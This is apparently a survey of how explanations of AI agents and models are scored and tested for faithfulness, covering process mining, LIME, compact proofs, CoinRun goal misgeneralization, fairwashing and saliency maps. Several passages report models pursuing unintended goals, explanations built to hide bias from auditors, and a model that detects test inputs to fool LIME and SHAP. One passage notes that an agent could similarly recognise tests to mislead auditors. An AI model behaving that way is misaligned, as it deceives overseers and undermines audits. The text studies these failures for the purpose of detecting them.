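D and E score best by a wide margin. The code's bit lengths set λ implicitly. A rule takes 6 bits and an error takes 8, so adding a rule shortens the total description if it prevents at least one error.

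If the log had nine decisions or fewer, A would have a smaller total than D even if D made no errors. This seems right, since a short log gives little reason to believe a detailed explanation.

### What happens when a measure is left out

Buijs and colleagues tested how much each measure contributes to a weighted sum by setting some weights to zero and seeing what kind of model scored best on the remaining measures. Their Evolutionary Tree Miner (ETM) starts with random process trees and scores them on a weighted average of fit, precision, simplicity and generalisation. It then repeatedly alters the trees and keeps the best ones, for up to 1,000 rounds.

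Their main log contains 100 simulated traces of a loan application. The lender first confirms the request by e-mail. Then, in varying order, it checks the applicant's credit history, calculates how much they can borrow and looks them up in its own system, skipping the look-up if they were already logged in. Finally, it accepts or rejects the application and notifies the applicant.

| Measures the ETM used | Fit | Precision | Simplicity | Generalisation |
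|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.737 | 0.681 |
| Precision only | 0.449 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.797 |
| Simplicity only | 0.504 | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.661 |
| Generalisation only | 0.961 | 0.394 | 0.923 | 0.916 |
| Fit and precision | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.560 | 0.657 |
| All except precision | 1.000 | 0.234 | 1.000 | 0.906 |
| All except simplicity | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| All except generalisation | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
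| All four | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.889 |

The tree found with precision alone permits a single trace, in which the lender calculates the loan capacity, checks the credit history and calculates the capacity again. No application in the log followed that trace. With fit and precision together, the ETM found a large tree that fits the log exactly but probably wouldn't cover new applications, much like candidate B. Without precision, it found a tree that permits far more than the log contains, as A does.

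Buijs and colleagues conclude that all four measures are necessary. This log supports a slightly weaker claim, because leaving out simplicity or generalisation alone made no difference, but leaving out both did.

With fit weighted ten times as heavily as each other measure, the ETM found a tree with perfect fit and a precision of 0.923. The tree fits perfectly because it lets the lender skip the look-up, but it also lets the lender skip both the credit check and the capacity calculation, although this never happened. The process that generated the log, written as a tree, fits the log equally well but scores lower on the other three measures, so the false tree scored better overall. For example, the true tree needs an extra node for the option to skip the look-up, which makes it less simple, and only ten traces use that node, which lowers the tree's generalisation score.

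They also applied the ETM to three logs from Dutch municipalities, with 105, 444 and 274 traces. With equal weights, its models averaged 0.927, 0.929 and 0.983 over the four measures. The best of four older algorithms averaged 0.830, 0.890 and 0.983. The comparison is biased towards the ETM, because the ETM maximises the same average that is used to judge the models. The results with more weight on fit are more informative.

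| Municipal log | Weight on fit | Fit | Precision | Simplicity | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.901 | 0.989 | 0.923 | 0.894 |
| First | 10 | 0.996 | 0.775 | 0.923 | 0.843 |
| Second | 1 | 0.863 | 0.982 | 0.923 | 0.947 |
| Second | 10 | 0.964 | 0.415 | 0.571 | 0.838 |
| Third | 1 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Third | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.502 | 0.857 | 0.900 |

In the third log, raising fit by the last 0.005 halved precision. A small final gain in fit can greatly reduce precision, probably because the model has to permit a few odd traces to achieve it. The weights are also hard to choose in advance. A weight of 10 was enough to bring fit close to 1 in the first log, but perfect fit in the third required a weight of 1,000.

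For this reason, Buijs and colleagues prefer to give the user a Pareto front of models. In one example, driving school students take lessons for a car or a motorbike, then a shared theory exam, then a practical test. The front contains a simpler model, which lets someone take car lessons and then the motorbike test, and a more precise model, which rules this out by including the theory exam twice. The user decides whether the extra precision is worth the duplication.

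A front can also contain useless models. The front for the loan log includes the tree that permits only one trace, because its precision is perfect. Buijs and colleagues hold that the other measures matter only once fit is acceptable, and a minimum fit, applied before building the front, would remove that tree. But they don't say what counts as acceptable, and with equal weights their method returned a model with a fit of only 0.863 on the second municipal log.

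### Explaining a single decision

The same trade-off arises when someone wants to explain one decision instead of the whole policy. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, looks for a simple model that imitates the original near the decision in question. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, follow LIME in defining an explanation as a model of low complexity that has high fidelity in some region. LIME's objective is a sum of two penalties:

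explanation of x = the model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x, L measures how badly g imitates f on those inputs, and Ω measures the complexity of g. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few features, and the user sets the maximum number of features. This limits the complexity of g, so LIME only has to minimise L.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, show that a low L can be misleading. They code each input as +1 or −1 and write an explanation as a list of weights w, so that its prediction for an input z is w·z. They then compare two errors:

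- The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over inputs z near x. It measures how well the explanation imitates the model in the neighbourhood.
- The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those nearby inputs for which w·z = w·x. It measures how often the model decides differently in cases that the explanation treats as the same.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it approved their loan because of their income and low debt. If the bank rejects 2% of similar applicants who meet the same income and debt conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. This error is probably closer to what the applicant cares about than the average fidelity over the neighbourhood.

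They trained neural networks on 16 public datasets and explained ten predictions from each, using five inputs per explanation. On new samples, LIME had a lower fidelity error than their exact method on 14 datasets. LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other. On the Nomao dataset, LIME had a fidelity error of 0.190, compared with 0.227 for the exact method, but a relevance error of 0.405, compared with 0.225.

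Koriche and colleagues attribute the reversal to a constraint called anchoring, which requires the explanation to match the model's output for the decision it explains (w·x = f(x)). Their methods enforce it, while LIME violated it in all 160 cases. LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to grow with its error at x (correlation 0.92). Candidate C for the invented robot has the same fault. It reproduces 81% of decisions, but it can't explain why the robot charged at a particular moment, because it predicts a different action for that moment.

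With anchoring, low fidelity error does guarantee low relevance error, up to a factor:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

Here k is the number of inputs in the explanation, and a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood. The factor was 4.79 in the main experiment, but the relevance error of the anchored explanations was never more than 1.95 times the fidelity error. For LIME, the ratio reached 5.22. The experiments used tables of data, such as housing and medical records, rather than agents, but an agent's choice in one situation is a prediction of the same form.

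### Whether simplicity must cost faithfulness

Rao (2025) argues mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that a simple explanation must be wrong somewhere. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour of a model f. If the shortest program for an explanation g is shorter than this by more than a constant c, so that K(g) < K(f) − c, then g and f must differ on at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also reproduce f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

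The theorem is correct but limits explanations less than it may seem to, because one wrong answer among billions of inputs would satisfy it. K(f) also depends on the network's behaviour, not its size, so a few rules might exactly reproduce the behaviour of a network with a billion weights. Rao proves that a model with a short program has an equally short explanation without errors.

Rao has a stronger result for random yes-or-no functions. The paper's counting argument shows that any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao states this for any explanation noticeably shorter than the table, which can't be right, because an explanation could copy nearly the whole table, guess the remaining answers and make very few errors. But a trained agent is unlikely to behave like a random function, since training rewards regular behaviour.

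For smooth functions, Rao shows that the number of bits sufficient for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is an upper bound, so a particular function may need far fewer. The number of inputs does seem to matter in practice, since Kohler and colleagues found it to be the best predictor of how interpretable their small policies were. Some small policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in their version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

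Fossemò and colleagues write that transparent systems often trade accuracy for explainability, which is a common view. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also objects to explaining black-box models after the fact, denies that models built to be interpretable from the start are generally less accurate. In 2022, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin showed that a small decision tree can always solve certain mazes optimally. Kohler and colleagues object that the three assumed these trees were interpretable because they were trees, and did not evaluate their interpretability.

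Even if Rudin is right, a simple model that does a task as well as a network may not explain the network. For example, the tree may take a different route through the maze. Rudin and Rao don't contradict each other, because Rudin is talking about success at a task and Rao about reproducing a particular model's behaviour.

Recent results on small surrogates also mostly concern success at the task. Kohler and colleagues found that making a policy more interpretable doesn't necessarily lower its reward, and that the best type of policy depends on the task. The best compromise was a small neural network in their spacecraft-landing task and a tree in Pong.

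*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* converts trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then removes branches, checking the reward as it goes. The initial trees matched the networks on several simple tasks, but on a walking task the tree earned 1,815 against the network's 3,917. Pruning usually cost little reward at first and then caused a sharp drop. On the landing task with continuous controls, though, the results were less orderly:

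| Leaves in the tree | Share of the original agent's reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree earned more reward than the 121-leaf tree, although rewards varied so much between runs that chance may explain some of the difference. The paper suggests that pruning can remove overfitted branches. It reports the trees' rewards but not how often they chose the same action as the agent, so its results can't show whether simplification made the trees less faithful.

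How much faithfulness an explanation loses when it is simplified depends on the agent. A short explanation may be almost perfectly faithful if the agent's behaviour is regular, but may not be if it is irregular. An analyst can measure the loss by checking how well explanations of several sizes agree with the agent's behaviour in the situations that matter.

### Compact proofs

The comparisons so far treat the agent as a black box. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses the agent's weights. The test turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value b. An explanation is better if the proof is shorter and b is closer to the true accuracy.

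The longest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least zero, which requires no computation. An explanation allows a proof between these extremes, because it identifies groups of inputs that the network handles in the same way, or parts of the network that hardly matter. The proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so an explanation that omits something important gives a weak guarantee.

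Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Their explanation is that each network gives exponentially more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
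|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tighter estimates | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. The last row shows that a weak guarantee can also come from a clumsy proof, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong.

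They also compared networks using the same type of proof. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and their guarantees were tighter for networks where this was more accurate. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. This is some evidence that the method measures faithfulness as well as simplicity.

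The main difficulty is noise. A network contains many small irregularities with no apparent pattern, which largely cancel out in practice. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without showing why it happens, so it has to add up the worst case for each irregularity. In one attempt, the resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, an explanation could be faithful for practical purposes but still fail this test. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case.

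Later papers have extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and argues that the earlier ones did not fully explain how the networks behave. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a layer that earlier work could describe only by running it on every input. It finds that the layer approximately computes an integral, and aims for proofs whose length grows linearly with the number of weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) argues that the method is hard to apply to larger models mainly because each proof must be written by hand. It tries to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks a network's internal activity into features.

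Ayonrinde and Jaburi value compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. Compact proofs could also separate candidates D and E, which tie under every other rule in this section. If the invented robot's network used the battery reading and ignored the lamp, a proof based on E would have to assume the worst case for the battery's unexplained effect. Its guarantee would probably be much weaker than that of a proof based on D.

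## Why a high-scoring explanation can give the wrong reasons

Candidates D and E for the invented warehouse robot have had the same fit, precision, generalisation and size throughout. Yet if D is right, the robot charges because its battery is low, and if E is right, it charges because a lamp is lit. The tie follows from a general argument:

1. The four measures depend only on the actions an explanation permits or predicts, the agent's recorded behaviour, and the explanation's own form and size.
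2. Two explanations can predict the same action in every recorded situation and be equally simple.
3. Two such explanations can give different reasons for the behaviour.
4. Therefore a correct and an incorrect explanation can get the same scores on all four measures.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory is true. The second premise is the easiest to challenge, since a varied enough record would include situations where the explanations disagree. But a few such situations barely change the scores, because the fit of two explanations can differ by at most the share of recorded decisions where they predict different actions. If the lamp had failed during one of the invented robot's 100 logged decisions, the fit of D and E would have differed by at most 0.01, which an analyst could easily dismiss as noise.

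### The broken lamp

Suppose the lamp on the invented robot's charging dock breaks, and the robot then makes 50 more decisions. In 10 of them the battery is low and the lamp is dark. The robot never charges. It picks up an item whenever it is empty-handed and delivers whenever it is carrying one.

| Candidate (invented robot) | Fit on the log | Fit with the lamp broken | Fit on all 150 decisions |
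|---|---|---|---|
| C: pick up or deliver | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| D: charge when the battery is low, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| E: charge when the lamp is lit, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

D is wrong about all ten low-battery decisions, so the robot evidently doesn't charge on a low battery alone. But C also scores 1.00 with the lamp broken, even though it leaves out charging. An analyst who had only the new decisions could not choose between C and E, and would need the old log to see that the robot charges at all.

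E could still be wrong, because the rule "it charges when the lamp is lit and the battery is low" gives the same predictions for all 150 decisions. That rule would describe a robot that charges because its battery is low but needs the lamp to find the dock. Testing this rule against E would require lighting the lamp while the battery is high. E has one fewer condition, but that is weak evidence about how the robot works.

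### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real case of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. "It seeks the coin" and "it runs to the right" explained this behaviour equally well.

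When the coin was then put in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin, which its trainers had intended as its goal, and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins would have been a poor way to discover this, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

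The behaviour that fitted "it runs to the right" also fitted "it runs to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. That matches what happened in the ordinary test levels, but it fails as an account of the agent's goal because the agent kept going when the wall was permeable.

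The network's second component, the critic, estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the component that chose the actions and the one that evaluated them favoured different things, and "the agent's goal" may not have a single correct description. Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps for the critic. These highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but the maps alone could not show whether the coin affected the critic's estimates.

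Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to seek coins wherever they were.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when too few levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average reward, and α ≤ ε,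 it may produce this agent. The same arithmetic gives the limit on the difference in fit between D and E. They propose continuing to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. This made agents more robust, though some still learned the wrong goal.

It would help to know in advance which of two goals an agent is likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, either in one stage or in two stages with a different target in each. They then had every agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of 102 trials, so there seems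 to be no simple rule for predicting which goal an agent will learn.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Knowing what an agent was last rewarded for is therefore not enough to know what it pursues. The preferences were still orderly enough that, with one score per object for each agent, Brown and Young could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

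Langosco and colleagues compare their problem with inferring a goal from behaviour. Some goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation, such as those that count the same reward in different units. Other goals lead to different behaviour only in situations nobody has tried yet, and tests such as moving the coin or breaking the lamp can distinguish them. Even then, an agent that seems to pursue one goal well may be pursuing a different goal badly.

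### Explanations built to mislead

A misleading explanation can arise without anyone designing it, as it did with the training levels that Langosco and colleagues chose. Someone defending a model can also deliberately search for an explanation that fits its behaviour well but hides the real reasons for it.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) did this with a model for bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant the model should and should not use. The students clearly wanted it to exclude race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. They wrote three explanations of it, which differed in which of these four facts they mentioned. Each of 41 students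 saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

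Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though every student was warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Comparing the explanations' fit would have helped little, because the most misleading one scored less than one percentage point below the one that disclosed race and gender.

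The explanations could omit race and gender because other facts about the defendants correlate with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can even have perfect fidelity. In their proof, two inputs always have the same value, the model uses one of them, and the explanation uses the other. The invented robot's lamp and battery were related in the same way until the lamp broke.

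Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search. They define unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. Their program, LaundryML, lists many rule lists that imitate a model and looks for those with a low value of:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × (number of rules)

A higher β favours explanations that look fairer. The chosen explanation was the rule list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model. For a model that predicts income, the chosen list had a fidelity of 0.908 and an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the model but the least important input to the rule list. For a model that predicts reoffending, the list had an unfairness of 0.080, compared with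 0.17 for the model, but its fidelity was only 0.748. This case is less worrying, because an auditor could reasonably reject an explanation that disagrees with the model on a quarter of its decisions.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues used four datasets and several types of model to look for explanations less than half as unfair as the model being explained.

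| Dataset | Unfairness of the models | Fidelity of the fairer-looking explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 to 0.17 | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 0.09 to 0.10 | Above 96% |
| Reoffending | 0.24 to 0.28 | Above 81% |
| Credit default | 0.02 to 0.03 | Above 90% |

The credit result means little, because those models were already nearly fair by this measure. The other results are more serious. The explanations did about as well on people whose data was not used to build them, so a held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The explanations also transferred between models. One written for a neural network agreed with it on 95% of people and with three other models on 93% to 95%, so high fidelity doesn't even show which model an explanation describes.

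Aïvodji and colleagues recommend looking at the Rashomon set, which is all the explanations that fit nearly as well as the best one, and reporting how widely their unfairness varies. The same method works for reasons unrelated to fairness. From the invented robot's original log, we could honestly have reported only that the robot charges because of the battery or the lamp, not which one.

Later attacks also target explanations of single decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and another common attribution method, SHAP, in 2020. Both methods query a model with artificial inputs. A biased model can detect inputs that look unlike its training data and pass them to a harmless model, so the attributions look fair even though the biased model still discriminates against real applicants. An agent that could recognise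 artificial test situations could mislead an auditor in the same way. The survey also reports a 2023 proof that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

### Rudin's objection to surrogates

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects surrogates altogether for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader who doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong can't trust the explanation or the model.

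Rudin adds that a surrogate may use different features from the model even when their predictions are almost identical. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. ProPublica may therefore have inferred a bias that COMPAS did not have, the opposite of the problem with Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations, which concealed a real bias. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

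Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof shows that a surrogate can make all the same predictions as the original, so the claim that no surrogate can have perfect fidelity is too strong in that sense of fidelity. A perfect surrogate could take over the decisions, but the original would still matter for some purposes, such as investigating why it caused an accident when it was deployed.

The point about the unknown 10% applies only if nobody can locate the errors. D's only error on the invented robot's original log occurs when the battery is low and the robot is carrying a load, so a reader can rely on D's predictions in other situations, at least while the lamp works. But comparing actions can't locate wrong reasons, so Rudin's point about features is harder to answer.

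Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Researchers once regarded attention weights, which show how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on this. Their warning applies less to a short rule list, because the rules are the whole computation. If the invented robot ran on such a list, we could read the rules to see whether it used the lamp. Readable models don't help an auditor whose agent is already a large neural network, or a developer who has no readable policy that can do the task.

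### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that every explanation is an approximation and will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". Researchers kept publishing counterexamples to show that particular methods were not faithful. Unlike Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that these results do little to show which explanations are good enough to use, because a counterexample nearly always exists.

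They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. They leave the exact definitions for other researchers to work out. For the invented robot, a graded verdict might be that D gives the wrong cue for charging but is right about picking up and delivering. This is more useful than calling D unfaithful, but a single overall grade could hide the charging error, which will leave the robot with a flat battery.

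Some researchers exclude people's ratings when scoring an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need it. They also advise against comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give for the correct answer, since a model's mistakes need faithful explanations too. A study of bail decisions supports their view, because students' trust depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender.

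In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts, and argue that explanations for users such as nurses should favour plausibility in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. A nurse who sees that a dosage recommendation depended on age by +0.12 and blood pressure by −0.08 still doesn't know why the change makes medical sense. They acknowledge that this approach leaves open how to keep explanations faithful. A medical justification may well be what the nurse needs, but it supports the recommendation without showing how the system reached it, and the nurse should know whether they are reading a justification or an account of the system's reasoning.

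A graded standard also needs a scale, and the existing scales conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common criteria, which test an explanation by changing parts of the input. For each pair of criteria, the paper constructs a case with two explanations where the first scores higher on one criterion and the second scores higher on the other.

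Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is not simply measurement error, because the criterion "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open what an explanation claims, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. An evaluator has to justify these choices for the specific setting. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

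## Testing the stated reasons by changing what the agent sees

Most tests of faithfulness assume that changing something an agent depends on should change what the agent does. An analyst alters or removes whatever is important according to the explanation, runs the agent again, and checks whether its output changes as claimed. The broken lamp on the invented warehouse robot's dock was an accidental test of this kind.

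### Three ways to score the change

Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. All three use s(x), the score a model gives its original choice in situation x, such as the robot's probability of charging. Infidelity tests a feature attribution φ. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale R, which is a set of important inputs with no numbers attached, often the inputs with the highest attributions.

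- infidelity = average over changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here I is a change to the input, φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Good explanations have low infidelity. They also have low sufficiency scores, because the rationale alone should keep the model's score high, and high comprehensiveness scores, because removing the rationale should lower it.

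Suppose the invented robot is empty-handed, its battery is low and the lamp is lit, so it charges with probability 1. Turning the lamp off lowers that probability by 1.0, to 0. Making the battery high instead, with the lamp still lit, lowers it by 0.8, to 0.2. One analyst attributes 0.9 to the battery and 0.8 to the lamp, and another attributes everything to the lamp. Each analyst's rationale is the input with the higher attribution, and infidelity is an average over changes to one input at a time.

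| Attribution (invented robot) | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 0.9, lamp 0.8 | (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Battery 0, lamp 1.0 | (0.8² + 0²) / 2 = 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Infidelity and comprehensiveness favour different analysts, and neither result is a mistake. The analyst who names both inputs does better on infidelity because those numbers are nearly right, while the other does better on comprehensiveness because that analyst correctly ranks the lamp first.

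When there are two inputs and the rationale contains one of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness always agree, because removing one input is the same as keeping only the other. With more inputs, the two measures can disagree. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, which has four inputs, the attribution with an infidelity of zero ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Removing the moments that matter

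For agents, researchers often measure lost reward instead of a change in one output. In the usual procedure, as described by Cheng and colleagues, researchers remove a fixed number of the pixels or time steps that an explanation marks as critical, let the agent keep playing, and use the drop in performance to measure the explanation's fidelity. They can also remove the uncritical ones, which should make little difference. They can remove a time step by making the agent act at random during it. *XRL-Bench* (2024) packages game environments, explanation methods and measures of fidelity and stability so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

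Lost reward is good evidence for a claim such as "this moment decided the game", but weaker evidence about the agent's reasons for acting. A random turn of the wheel on a cliff road is disastrous whatever the driver was paying attention to.

### Changing the game to test a saliency map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about game-playing agents, in a total of 46 claims. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

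Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for these claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, using versions of the games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. They made three kinds of saliency map for each altered game.

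In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the account were right, the tunnel should have stayed salient wherever it was. But it became less salient when Atrey and colleagues moved the wall to the left, and more salient when they moved the wall to the right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't mirror the map either. These results show that the map was poor evidence for the account. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general, which goes a little too far because they measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

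In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, and counted it down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map had highlighted something that apparently did matter to the agent, but it gave little idea of how much.

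The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, which would suggest the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. This had looked true to people watching the maps, but over 1,000 frames there was no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. They studied only two games and one training method, so they can't say how often claims based on these maps are false, but anyone who makes such a claim should test it.

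### How far later methods answer the criticism

Later work only partly answers this criticism. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that nobody can check an explanation of a trained network against the network's true workings, because nobody knows them. One earlier team compared an agent's saliency maps with human eye movements, but this shows only whether the agent resembles people.

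Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a test object. The console's workings are fully known, and the rebuilt version also supports gradients, which many attribution methods need. It matches a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. In *Space Invaders*, an ordinary gradient showed no influence of the joystick on the screen, although the joystick moves the player's cannon. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number, and gradients can't pass through a choice between whole numbers. A modified gradient correctly put all its weight on the cannon. This clearly shows that an attribution can be wrong, but the test was on the console, not an agent. Maier and colleagues write that their system is not yet a benchmark.

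*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Atrey and colleagues asked for. Its benchmark uses three agents trained on the open-world game Crafter. One agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. For each of 41 scenarios, a language model explains the agent's behaviour. Another language model turns the explanation into five predictions of what the agent would do if some part of the situation were different. The benchmark then makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions.

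| Source of the explanation | Share of predictions correct |
|---|---|
| A dashboard of standard explanation tools | 0.20 |
| A language model given the tools' output | 0.14 |
| A language model that also reflects on its draft | 0.18 |
| A language model that tests its draft on the agent (FAX) | 0.46 |

Kim and colleagues propose FAX, a method that splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the situation and running the agent, and drops or rewrites those that fail. Reflection without these tests hardly helped. The language model on its own scored 0.99 for fluency but got 86% of its predictions wrong, so fluency was not a sign of faithfulness.

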